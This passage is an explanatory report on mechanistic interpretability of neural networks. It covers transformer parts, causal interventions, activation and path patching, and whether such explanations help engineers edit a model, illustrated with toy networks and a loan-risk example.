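# Causal explanations of neural network mechanisms as a guide to changing a model

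## What is a causal, mechanistic explanation of a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them over many examples until the program's outputs score well on some measure. The trained network may translate French or recognise a dog in a photograph, but nobody has written down the steps it uses. A mechanistic explanation describes those steps for a particular behaviour by identifying the internal parts involved and how they interact to produce the output. The explanation is causal if it also predicts what happens to the behaviour when someone changes one of the parts.

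Engineers are most interested in that last property. They often have a trained network that does nearly what they want, and would like to change one behaviour without changing the rest, a goal known as targeted adaptation. They can retrain the network broadly on new examples, which risks damaging abilities they meant to keep, or they can look for the mechanism behind that behaviour and change only that. The second approach requires an explanation good enough to act on, and it has to work better than simpler methods that don't need one.

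### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models. The usual description of a transformer comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study by the AI company Anthropic.

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A stack of layers then updates the vector at each token position. Each layer contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron), and both add their output to what is already there:

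vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, so earlier layers affect later ones through it, and whatever one layer adds stays available until another layer cancels it. Researchers still use this description. For example, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same equation.

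An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and their job is to move information between token positions. At position i, a head scores every position j up to and including i, converts the scores into attention weights A(i, j) that sum to one, and adds up what it reads there:

head output at i = sum over j of A(i, j) × (stream at j) × W_OV

The matrix W_OV determines what an attention head copies and in what form. Another matrix, W_QK, determines the attention weights. A researcher can therefore study which tokens the head attends to separately from what it copies from them.

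An MLP layer is made up of neurons and processes each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function (a common choice replaces negative values with zero). It then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds the scaled vector to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the weights in the sum as a pattern detector and the fixed vector as what the neuron contributes when the pattern is present.

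After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Since the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is a sum with one term per attention head, one per MLP layer and one for the original token vector. A researcher can therefore calculate how much each head directly raises or lowers the logit for "Paris" after "The capital of France is". However, models rescale the stream before the unembedding by a factor that depends on the whole stream, and the sum is exact only if the researcher holds that factor constant. The calculation also omits each head's indirect effects, which come from changing the input to later layers.

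A network's weights stay the same from one input to the next, whereas an activation is the value that part of the network takes while processing a particular input. A component is any part that a researcher can act on separately, such as a neuron, an attention head, a weight matrix or a whole layer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) call the chosen size of component the granularity of an analysis.

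### A network as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables. Some, called exogenous variables, get their values from outside the model, and each of the others has a function that computes its value from other variables. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in the Google DeepMind paper *The Hydra Effect* that a neural network already has this form. Its input is exogenous, its activations and outputs are the other variables, and its layers supply the functions. They add that this describes only the causal structure of the computation, not whether the network has learned the causal structure of the world.

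An intervention sets an internal value directly and recomputes everything downstream of it. The notation do(Z = z′) means that the constant z′ replaces the function that normally computes Z, while every other function stays the same.

A network with one input x, two neurons a and b, and an output y is enough to show what this adds:

a = max(0, 2x − 1)

b = max(0, 5 − a)

y = a + 4b

| Run with x = 2 | a | b | y |
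|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| do(a = 0) | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| do(b = 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Removing neuron a raises y from 11 to 20. The direct effect is a drop of 3, because a is 3 and enters the output with a weight of +1. But a also suppresses b, which has a weight of +4, so removing a increases b and adds 12 to y. The total effect is therefore a rise of 9. In the last row, setting b to zero leaves a at 3 because a comes before b, so causation runs only from a to b.

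Cirillo and colleagues applied the same operation to a real network, a transformer that classifies sounds from spectrograms (pictures of a sound's frequencies over time). They gave it a recording of rain and replaced the output of its first MLP layer with the output saved from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. Replacing the output of only the second or only the third MLP layer gave the same result. Replacing an activation with one from a different input is called activation patching.

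### Why a fully visible network still needs explaining

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and manipulate every variable in a trained neural network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. In one obvious sense, they say, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about the network.

A list of every neuron's value, with the functions that link those values, would be a correct causal account of a model's output, but it would be too long to be useful to a reader. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so a model with 50 layers and a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions would have two million neurons. On a prompt of 1,000 tokens, those neurons would take two billion values.

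People want a smaller model that is faithful to the large one, which requires more than giving the same outputs. For every x between 0.5 and 3, the two-neuron network above computes exactly 23 − 6x. That formula is simpler than the network, but it contains neither a nor b, so it can't be used to predict what happens under do(a = 0). An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the network's internal computation, and interventions test whether it does. Geiger and colleagues formalize this requirement in their theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model correctly simplifies a detailed one.

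Small faithful models may not always exist. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, while nobody has found a compact way to evaluate a position in Go, and networks that play Go well are correspondingly intricate. They expect networks with broad abilities to be even more intricate, because most of what such a network has stored is detail about a complicated world. They also conclude that, for anyone who wants to alter a system later, its learning rule, architecture and training objective are far more useful to know than its finished weights, which amounts to an argument for retraining.

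Their argument from compression is strong against explaining a whole network but weaker against explaining one behaviour. A network may store a million unrelated facts and still use only a few components to make verbs agree with their subjects. Whether behaviours separate that cleanly is an empirical question.

### What heatmaps and probes leave out

Older methods of explanation avoid the problem of the network's size by explaining less. An input heatmap, for example, scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. The scores can come from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input number changes, or from deleting a word and recording how far the probability of the answer falls.

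In the two-neuron network at x = 2, the gradient is −6. Multiplying it by the input, a common way of turning sensitivity into importance, gives −12. The score is correct in that raising x lowers y. But x is the only input, so a heatmap must assign it all the influence, and it shows neither neuron. Deleting a word is a causal experiment on the input, but it leaves the network's interior unexamined. Heatmaps take little compute, often a single forward pass and a single backward pass, and they suit a user who wants to know which words mattered, but they give little help to an engineer deciding which weights to change.

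A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's internal activations. High accuracy shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose the small network had a third neuron, c = x, whose connection to the output had weight zero. A probe on c would recover the input perfectly, but do(c = 100) would leave y at 11. In this network, the zero weight makes it clear that c has no effect on the output. In a transformer, an activation's influence runs through thousands of later components, and no single weight shows whether the activation affects the output.

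Being able to decode information from a system doesn't show that the system represents it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it. Probes have had trouble showing even that the information is present. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that in badly controlled experiments many probing methods seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones.

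A probe can still be the first step in a causal experiment. Millière and Buckner describe work by Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) on BERT, an earlier language model. The researchers trained probes to detect whether a word lies inside a relative clause, then changed the model's activations just enough to cross the probes' dividing line and encode the wrong answer. The model's errors in verb agreement shifted in the direction that linguistic theory predicts. The intervention thus provided evidence that BERT uses the information the probes detected.

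### Where "mechanistic" comes from

Explaining by mechanism is much older than neural networks, but its current form comes from philosophers of biology. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Their main example is the synapse, where one nerve cell releases molecules that diffuse across a gap and bind to receptors, changing the second cell's voltage. An explanation that runs from A to B to C is incomplete if nobody can say what activity takes B to C.

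Craver's later work supplied the standard picture of a mechanism, which puts a system's behaviour at the top and its organized parts and their activities beneath. Every mechanism is a mechanism for some behaviour, so which parts belong to it depends on that behaviour. Craver's criterion for whether a part belongs is mutual manipulability, which requires that changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole and that changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, by Craver, Glennan and Povich, defends a revised form of this criterion against critics. In a neural network, a probe provides evidence about the second condition at most, by showing that activations differ when the input differs. Testing the first condition requires intervening on the component.

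*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies biologists' working method to deep networks. A researcher breaks a behaviour into sub-operations, assigns each to a component (localization), and then reassembles the pieces into a working model. The paper's example of the full cycle is a 2021 OpenAI project on the part of an image classifier that detects curves. The team worked out that part's algorithm and set out to rebuild it from scratch in a new network.

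Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his group's work from heatmaps. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current senses of the term. The loosest covers all interpretability research, while the narrow technical sense requires a claim about causal mechanisms in a network's intermediate activations. The narrow sense excludes tests that only compare inputs with outputs, and descriptions of activations that nobody has checked by intervening. An engineer needs this sense because a description without a causal claim gives her no reason to expect that changing a component will change the behaviour.

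Some researchers want an even narrower definition that requires an unbroken causal path from input to output. For example, given the sequence ABABA, attention heads called induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier A, which helps the model predict B. This explanation meets the narrow definition, but the stricter one also requires explaining how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how attending to B becomes a prediction of B.

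Explanations of this kind mostly consist of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input or the computation that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Features and circuits do not correspond one-to-one with neurons. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, though this causes some interference between them. An engineer who switches off one neuron to remove one feature may therefore disturb others.

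### Ways to change a trained model

Engineers adapt a model in five main ways. Prompting changes the input text without changing the weights. Full fine-tuning continues training on new examples and can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices, and the product of each pair is a correction added to one large weight matrix. Model editing directly changes selected weights to alter a specific fact or behaviour. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour in a chosen way.

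The first three work without explaining the model's internals. Model editing and steering need at least a place to intervene, which a mechanistic explanation could help identify. But the experiments that support an explanation are different operations from the change an engineer wants to make. Activation patching fixes a value during one run, which Geiger and colleagues call a hard intervention. Changing the weights is closer to what they call a soft intervention, because it gives a component a new function that applies to every input. In the two-neuron network, do(a = 0) at x = 2 changes the output from 11 to 20. If an engineer permanently deleted neuron a to get that result, the output would also be 20 at every other value of x.

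## What must an explanation tell an engineer who wants to change a model?

An engineer who deletes a neuron to correct one output also changes other outputs, so knowing that the neuron has a causal effect isn't enough. Most of the additional information she needs would be useless to other people who want the same model explained.

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) builds a theory of explanation on that difference between audiences. Zednik argues that a system is opaque only to a particular person who lacks the knowledge her role requires. His main example is a machine-learning system that estimates a loan's risk from the applicant's income, date of birth and home address. Operators, such as the teller who enters the data, ask what the system does, meaning which inputs it takes and which outputs it gives. Examiners, such as regulators, ask why it gives those outputs. They want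 to know which facts about the world the score tracks, for instance whether the model has learned to link a foreign birthplace with high risk. Creators, who build and maintain the system, ask how it gets from input to output and where each step happens.

Creators need to know the how and the where because they have to intervene on the system. A system passes through intermediate states between input and output, and someone who knows one of those states, or the rule that leads from it to the next, can change the system's overall behaviour by changing that state or rule. Changing an input also changes the output, but Zednik thinks interventions on the intermediate states are far more systematic. An engineer who corrects how the model uses birth dates corrects every score, not just the one a teller would fix by correcting a single birth date.

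Zednik uses "where" to mean physical hardware, such as the chip that runs part of a self-driving car's vision system. An engineer who adapts a language model rarely cares which chip it runs on. In their comparison of methods from neuroscience with methods for interpreting neural networks, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) put attention heads, weights and layers in the place Zednik gives to hardware. This is the sense of "where" that matters for targeted adaptation.

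Zednik doubts that a list of weights ever answers a how-question well, because nobody can tell in advance whether changing one weight will transform the model's behaviour or make no visible difference. A better answer describes the categories the model has learned. The loan system, for example, might have a category that roughly matches "foolhardy", and might place in it an applicant who once lost money in a Ponzi scheme but looks unremarkable to the bank's staff.

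Only some answers of this kind give the engineer something to change. Zednik describes work by Bau and colleagues (2018) on networks that generate photographs of scenes such as churches. They found neurons that were active where a picture contained trees. Switching those neurons off removed the trees and left the rest of the picture convincing. They also improved the pictures by finding and switching off neurons responsible for unwanted textures. Hupkes and colleagues (2018) studied networks that evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right, and used probes to find out which procedure the networks follow. After reading the 3, a network that works out brackets first should hold the value −1, and one that keeps a running total should hold 6. The probes' outputs fitted the running total better. That answers a how-question, but Zednik sees no clear way to use a probe's output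 to modify the network. Ravfogel and colleagues partly fill this gap with an experiment on BERT, in which they used probes to determine how to alter the activations.

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should work out a model's functional organisation (which parts do which jobs and how the jobs fit together), not just answer separate questions about the model. They say this allows experts to control the model and predict its behaviour in new situations. Their example is CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with text from the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this problem, and a heatmap that highlights the label doesn't explain why CLIP relies on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both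 to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and predict.

The case is better evidence that explanations help engineers predict a model's behaviour than that they help engineers control it. If the same neurons respond to both pictures and words, an engineer who switches them off to stop CLIP reading labels may also make it worse at recognising objects. Kästner and Crook accept that research of this kind takes much more time and skilled labour than running a standard explanation tool, and that it may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high.

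### Explanations that answer "what if?" questions

Philosophers of science have a precise account of why explaining something helps people change it. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, holds that a good explanation shows how an outcome would have differed under different conditions, not just that the outcome was to be expected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, explaining why a quantity E has the value e requires a rule E = f(C) that holds when somebody intervenes on C, and the actual value of C. Together, these must imply that E has the value e. The rule must also give the right E for at least some other values of C.

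This condition rules out factors that merely accompany an outcome. A man who takes birth control pills doesn't become pregnant, but he wouldn't become pregnant without them either, so the pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant. Similarly, a component may be active every time a model gives a certain answer without affecting that answer.

Some rules hold over a wider range of interventions than others, a property that Woodward calls invariance. Hooke's law, F = −kX, says that a spring pulls back in proportion to its extension. It is correct over a range of extensions and fails once the spring breaks. Someone designing a kitchen scale can rely on it as long as she knows where the range ends. Hitchcock and Woodward give an even more limited example, a formula for the height of one particular plant:

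height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertilizer + U

U stands for unknown sources of error. The equation is far from a law of nature, but they count it as explanatory if it gives roughly the right change in height for some changes in water and fertilizer.

In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) objects that early versions of this theory give no reason to think a compact explanation is ever better than a detailed one. The objection has some force for neural networks, since the full list of weights is enough to answer any what-if question. But the engineer has a practical reason to want the compact version, because she must pick one of billions of possible changes and can't try them all.

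### Why a proven cause may not give a usable fix

An explanation can satisfy Woodward's condition and still be of little use to an engineer. He and colleagues think that understanding in an applied field is best measured by whether people can repair existing systems or train better ones, and they warn that some proven causal links between a component and a behaviour don't help with either. One reason is self-repair, in which the rest of the network compensates for a change to one component and may prevent the expected effect. Another is multiple realizability, meaning that different mechanisms can do the same job, so a result from one model, or from one set of inputs to it, may not hold elsewhere.

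They add that researchers often don't know why a mechanism developed. For example, researchers have argued that induction heads account for most of a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, but that work doesn't establish why training produces these heads. The cause could be the architecture or the training settings. According to He and colleagues, an engineer who doesn't know which will find it hard to edit such a system effectively or to build another that works the same way.

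The type of experiment also matters. If replacing a component's activation changes the answer, changing that component is sufficient to change the behaviour. The component may not be necessary, because other components may be able to produce the same behaviour. In Cirillo and colleagues' sound classifier, replacing the activations of any one of three layers switched the answer from "rain" to "vacuum cleaner". An engineer could use any of these layers to make the network answer "vacuum cleaner", but would learn very little from the experiment about which layer to change to stop it from ever giving that answer.

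To test for separate mechanisms, neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to region A impairs ability X but not Y, and damage to region B impairs Y but not X. An engineer could run the same test on two groups of components before editing either, but only for abilities she thinks to measure. He et al. also note that a component's role may vary from task to task, so a clear result on two tasks doesn't show what the component does on a third.

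### What makes an explanation actionable

Interpretability researchers have begun to set standards for usefulness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that earlier surveys treated mechanistic interpretability mainly as an observational science and gave no systematic account of how to act on its findings. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) define work that sets out to explain a model as actionable if it produces insights that guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability, such as better performance or safety. They count a decision as an action only if people would not have made it without the insight. On this definition, an engineer who studies a circuit and then makes the change she would have made anyway has not acted on the explanation.

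Orgad and colleagues grade actionability along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a remark that the findings "could inform safety research" to full implementation details. Validation is how well researchers have tested whether the action helps. Work that starts low on both can still be useful later. They cite a 2021 proposal that MLP layers act as a kind of memory, which recommended no particular action but gave later researchers a starting point for model editing.

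For individual projects, they offer a checklist. The researcher should define the problem, decide who will use the result, and propose a concrete action. She should then carry out the action herself where possible, using large models and realistic data. Finally, she should judge success by whether the result beats standard methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, holds up in other models and settings, leaves unrelated abilities intact, and makes sense to its intended users.

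Much current work falls short of this, and Orgad and colleagues give several reasons. Researchers can publish a paper for its new method alone, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Many experiments use small models and examine the prediction of a single token, while people use language models to write whole passages. Most engineers also lack the specialist knowledge needed to use the tools. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were judged insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

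Lack of access is a harder limit, because most of these methods need the model's weights and activations, and the companies that own many of the most powerful models don't release them. An outside engineer may have a published explanation of such a model but no way to use it. Owners don't have this problem. Orgad and colleagues mention, for example, that Anthropic examined the internal activations of its model Claude during a safety audit.

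### Seven requirements

None of these works lists everything an engineer needs. The seven requirements in the table are a synthesis of them, and some have firmer support than others.

| Requirement | What the engineer must know | Where the support comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Which components to change | Zednik on where-questions, with components in place of hardware |
| Function | What those components compute | Zednik on how-questions; Kästner and Crook on functional organisation |
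| Means of change | An operation on the components that she is able to carry out | Zednik on the limits of probes; Orgad and colleagues on access to weights |
| Range of inputs | For which inputs the explanation holds | Woodward on invariance; He and colleagues on multiple realizability |
| Side effects | What else the components do | Orgad and colleagues on preserving other abilities; He and colleagues on roles that vary by task |
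| Persistence | Whether the change will survive further training | He and colleagues on how mechanisms develop, indirectly |
| Advantage | Whether a simpler method would do as well | Orgad and colleagues on comparison with standard methods |

Persistence has the weakest support, since none of these authors states it as a condition, but there is a practical reason to include it. Zednik counts administrators who may fine-tune a system after its release among its creators, and if their fine-tuning undoes an edit, someone has to make the edit again.

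A mechanism's location also depends on how the engineer divides up the network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea of a single correct division. They would judge a division by how well it supports prediction and intervention, so an engineer may work with whole layers for one change and single neurons for another.

### A loan-risk model in a new country

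Suppose the bank in Zednik's example opens branches abroad and uses the same model there. At home, people who often change address have tended to default. In the new country, most young tenants have one-year leases, so they move often, but they repay as reliably as anyone else. The bank wants the model to stop penalising them and otherwise stay the same.

An invented model with a single internal neuron is enough to show what the engineer is up against. Let m be the number of times an applicant has moved in five years and d the number of payments he has missed. The neuron computes

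u = max(0, m + 2d − 3)

and the model's output is

risk = 0.10 + 0.15u, up to a maximum of 1

A tenant with five moves and no missed payments has u = 2 and a risk score of 0.40, as does a late payer with one move and two missed payments. The bank wants the tenant's score to fall to 0.10 and the late payer's to stay at 0.40.

| Change to the model | Tenant (m = 5, d = 0) | Late payer (m = 1, d = 2) |
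|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Delete u | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Remove the connection from m to u | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Remove the connection and change −3 to −2 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

An engineer who knows only where the problem is will try the change in the second row. Setting u to zero lowers the tenant's score to 0.10, which proves that the neuron causes the high score, but it also makes the late payer look safe. To find the change in the last row, she has to know what the neuron computes. The neuron adds moves to missed payments, so she can hold the number of moves at one and let missed payments count as before.

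She must also be able to make the change. If the bank rents the model from a supplier that keeps the weights, she can't do so even if she knows exactly which two numbers to alter.

A real model would have many more neurons, and her explanation might hold for only some of the applicants. If she worked it out from the files of people in their twenties, a different neuron might be responsible for older applicants' high scores, and her edit would then leave those scores unchanged. She would need to repeat the intervention on applicants of other ages and incomes before claiming to have fixed the problem for applicants in general.

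The edit has side effects even in this tiny model. An applicant with two missed payments and no moves goes from 0.25 to 0.40, because the old model counted staying put in his favor. Whether the bank should accept that depends on whether staying put predicts repayment in the new country. If the bank uses the same copy of the model at home, the edit will make it worse there.

Further training could also undo the engineer's change. If the bank updates the model every year on loans from both countries, moving will still be associated with default in the domestic loans, and training may restore the connection she removed. She could freeze the two numbers she changed, but training might then build the same connection through another neuron.

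She may not have needed the explanation at all. She could have left the model alone and entered m = 1 for every applicant in the new country. In this model, that gives the same risk scores as her edit and requires neither the weights nor any knowledge of u. A heatmap showing that moves raise the score would have been enough to give her the idea. The internal edit is better only if something else depends on the true value of m. For instance, if the model also issues fraud warnings based on changes of address, entering a false value would disable them, but editing u would not.

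Fine-tuning, the other obvious alternative, would probably be the better choice if the bank had many local loans with known outcomes. A bank that has just arrived doesn't have many, because it takes years to find out who repays. This shortage of data is the best argument for using the explanation here.

### Do compact explanations lose the edge cases?

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues against searching for mechanistic explanations of large models. It reasons that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while people can work with perhaps a paragraph, and that a model whose behaviour fit in a paragraph would not need to be so large. Comp
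ressing the behaviour into a short explanation keeps the main patterns but drops the unusual cases that no simple rule handles correctly, and failures in these cases are often the harmful ones. The essay cites a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components involved in one task, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

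The essay recommends starting from patterns of activity across many neurons instead of from single neurons and circuits. This conflicts less with a mechanistic approach than it appears to because, as Williams and colleagues point out, mechanisms exist at many levels and such an approach needn't treat the lowest as the most important. An engineer who changes a model by acting on a broad pattern of activity still has to meet the same seven requirements.

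The argument about terabytes, like Lillicrap and Kording's argument from compression, counts mainly against explaining a whole model. Kästner and Crook reply to similar doubts that fairly abstract descriptions are often sufficient, and that an explanation can be useful without covering every parameter. Orgad and colleagues say that even partial insights can rule out hypotheses and guide the design of a solution. Similarly, a gardener can use Hitchcock and Woodward's plant formula without knowing what U contains.

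These replies show that an incomplete explanation can be useful, but acting on it may still be unsafe because an edit to the weights applies to every input, including those the explanation leaves out. Suppose the bank's software records m = 99 when an applicant has no address history. The old model gives these people the maximum risk of 1, and the bank's staff then check their files by hand. The engineer has studied ordinary applicants and describes u as a neuron that responds to people who move a lot. After her edit, an applicant with no address history and no missed payments gets a risk of 0.10 and receives a loan without any check.

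The danger the essay describes is therefore real, but she can use her explanation, even though it is incomplete, to look for it. She knows that the edit can alter a risk score only when m is not 1, so she can sort the files by m, compare the old and new scores at the extremes, and find the 99s at once. Fine-tuning could have changed the same applicants' scores, and she would have had no such guide to which files to check. Her check works only if the records include someone without an address history. In the Chinchilla study, the researchers found the limits of their explanation in much the same way, by changing the format of the task and measuring again.

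## How do researchers find the parts that cause a behaviour?

The bank's engineer had only one neuron to examine. Even GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads and about 37,000 MLP neurons, and most of them contribute little to any one behaviour. Researchers usually find the ones that matter by activation patching or a faster approximation of it.

### Patching one activation at a time

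Suppose a researcher wants to know which components make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". She pairs this clean prompt with a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which differs only in the landmark and which the model completes with "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the experiment as three runs of the model:

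1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the value saved from the clean prompt, and let everything downstream recompute.

She then measures how far the replacement moved the output back towards "Paris". The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome":

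share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after the patch, the component restores (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 75% of the difference. The researcher repeats the patched run for every component and averages over many pairs of prompts. The shares needn't add up to 100%, because two components in a chain can each restore most of the difference.

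Logit differences suit this work because components add their outputs together, so a component that adds 2 to the difference gets the same score whatever the difference was before. The change in probability, however, depends on the starting difference. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, adding 2 in favour of "Paris" would raise its probability from 50% to 88% if the two logits started equal, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% if the logit for "Paris" was already 4 higher.

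Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that logit differences can mislead too. A patch that simply damages the model tends to bring the two logits together. In the example, that would move the difference from −1 to 0 and count as 25% restored, although the model would no longer favour either answer. They advise checking each logit separately.

### Choosing the prompts and the replacement

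A patch detects only components that carry information that differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest several prompts to pair with "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation finds components that track the language. To find what makes the model retrieve a city rather than a country, a researcher can compare "in the city of" with "in the country of". She would need another pair to find a component that does the same thing in all these prompts, such as one that makes the model expect a place name.

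She can also replace the activation with something other than its value on a second prompt. The two-neuron network from the start of the report shows how much the choice of replacement matters. When x = 2, neuron a is 3 and the output y is 11.

| Replacement for a | New value of a | y |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 20 |
| Mean over x = 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Value at x = 3 | 5 | 5 |

The output rises, stays the same or falls, and each result correctly answers a different question. Replacing a with zero shows what happens when the neuron contributes nothing. But zero isn't a neutral value, since later components may rely on the neuron's usual output.

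Replacing a component's output with its mean over a dataset removes only the information that varies across the dataset. If a head outputs the name of a person, its mean output over many sentences still indicates that a name is coming, but not which name. Replacing the output with its value on another input tests whether the component carries the difference between the two inputs. This has the advantage of using a value that the network really produces, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it in most situations.

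Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study how models recall facts, needs only one prompt. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the prompt's key words, such as "Eiffel Tower", and then restores the clean activations one place at a time. This is convenient when no matching second prompt exists, but the noise can put the network into states that never occurred in training.

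Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to the subject of a prompt with swapping in another subject, such as a different landmark, on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Noise gave a clear peak in the effect of the MLP layers around layer 16. With swapped subjects the peak was two to five times lower. Causal tracing also restores several neighbouring layers at once, and in their tests this gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects. They don't conclude that the sharper peaks are false, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model the swaps gave the sharper result. Still, a researcher can't tell from a peak alone how much of it comes from the network and how much from the method.

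### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

All these experiments restore a behaviour by putting a clean activation into a corrupted run, which tests whether a component's clean value is sufficient for the behaviour. To test whether that value is necessary, a researcher can do the opposite and put a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks.

The results can disagree completely. Suppose a component C produces the right answer from the outputs of A and B:

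| How C works | Restore A alone | Break A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | The answer is lost |
| C needs only one of A and B | The answer returns | No effect |

Heimersheim and Nanda note that both arrangements occur in transformers. An attention head that depends on an earlier head behaves like the first row, and a head with a backup behaves like the second. A researcher who runs only one of the two experiments can therefore miss both A and B.

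Restoring a late component can also hide the role of earlier ones, because its clean value already reflects their effects. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", while restoring the head alone has no effect, even though breaking either one destroys the answer.

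An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour should therefore run the breaking experiment, which resembles her intended change.

### Testing a single connection

Patching a component changes the input to every component that uses its output. In the two-neuron network, setting a to zero changes y (normally 11) both directly and through b. Path patching changes the value along only one route. If b receives the zero but the output still receives the original 3, then b rises to 5 and y is 3 + 20 = 23. If only the output receives the zero, b stays at 2 and y is 8.

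Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths through a network. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that both add to a running sum, this gives

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

With all four copies equal, this is the original network. To test whether f₁ uses what f₀ produces, the researcher changes x₃ to another input and leaves the other copies alone. A full hypothesis lists every path that is supposed to matter, and the researcher feeds another input to all the rest:

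proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the unlisted paths patched) / (average change with all paths patched)

They applied this to induction heads, the heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence, in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. On the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, and the induction heads in the second layer use these marks to find what followed the current token when it last appeared. The paths in this account explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's predictions, so the account included the right heads but left out most of the routes by which information reached them. Allowing the other first-layer heads to pass on information about the token at their own position raised the figure to 48.6%, and the researchers then refined the hypothesis further.

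### A circuit that researchers found by hand

The best-known use of path patching is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small. The model is long obsolete, but researchers still use the circuit from this study to test new methods. The task is to supply the last word of a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average logit difference across all of them is 3.56. The researchers made corrupted prompts by replacing the names in each sentence with three unrelated ones, so that no name appeared twice.

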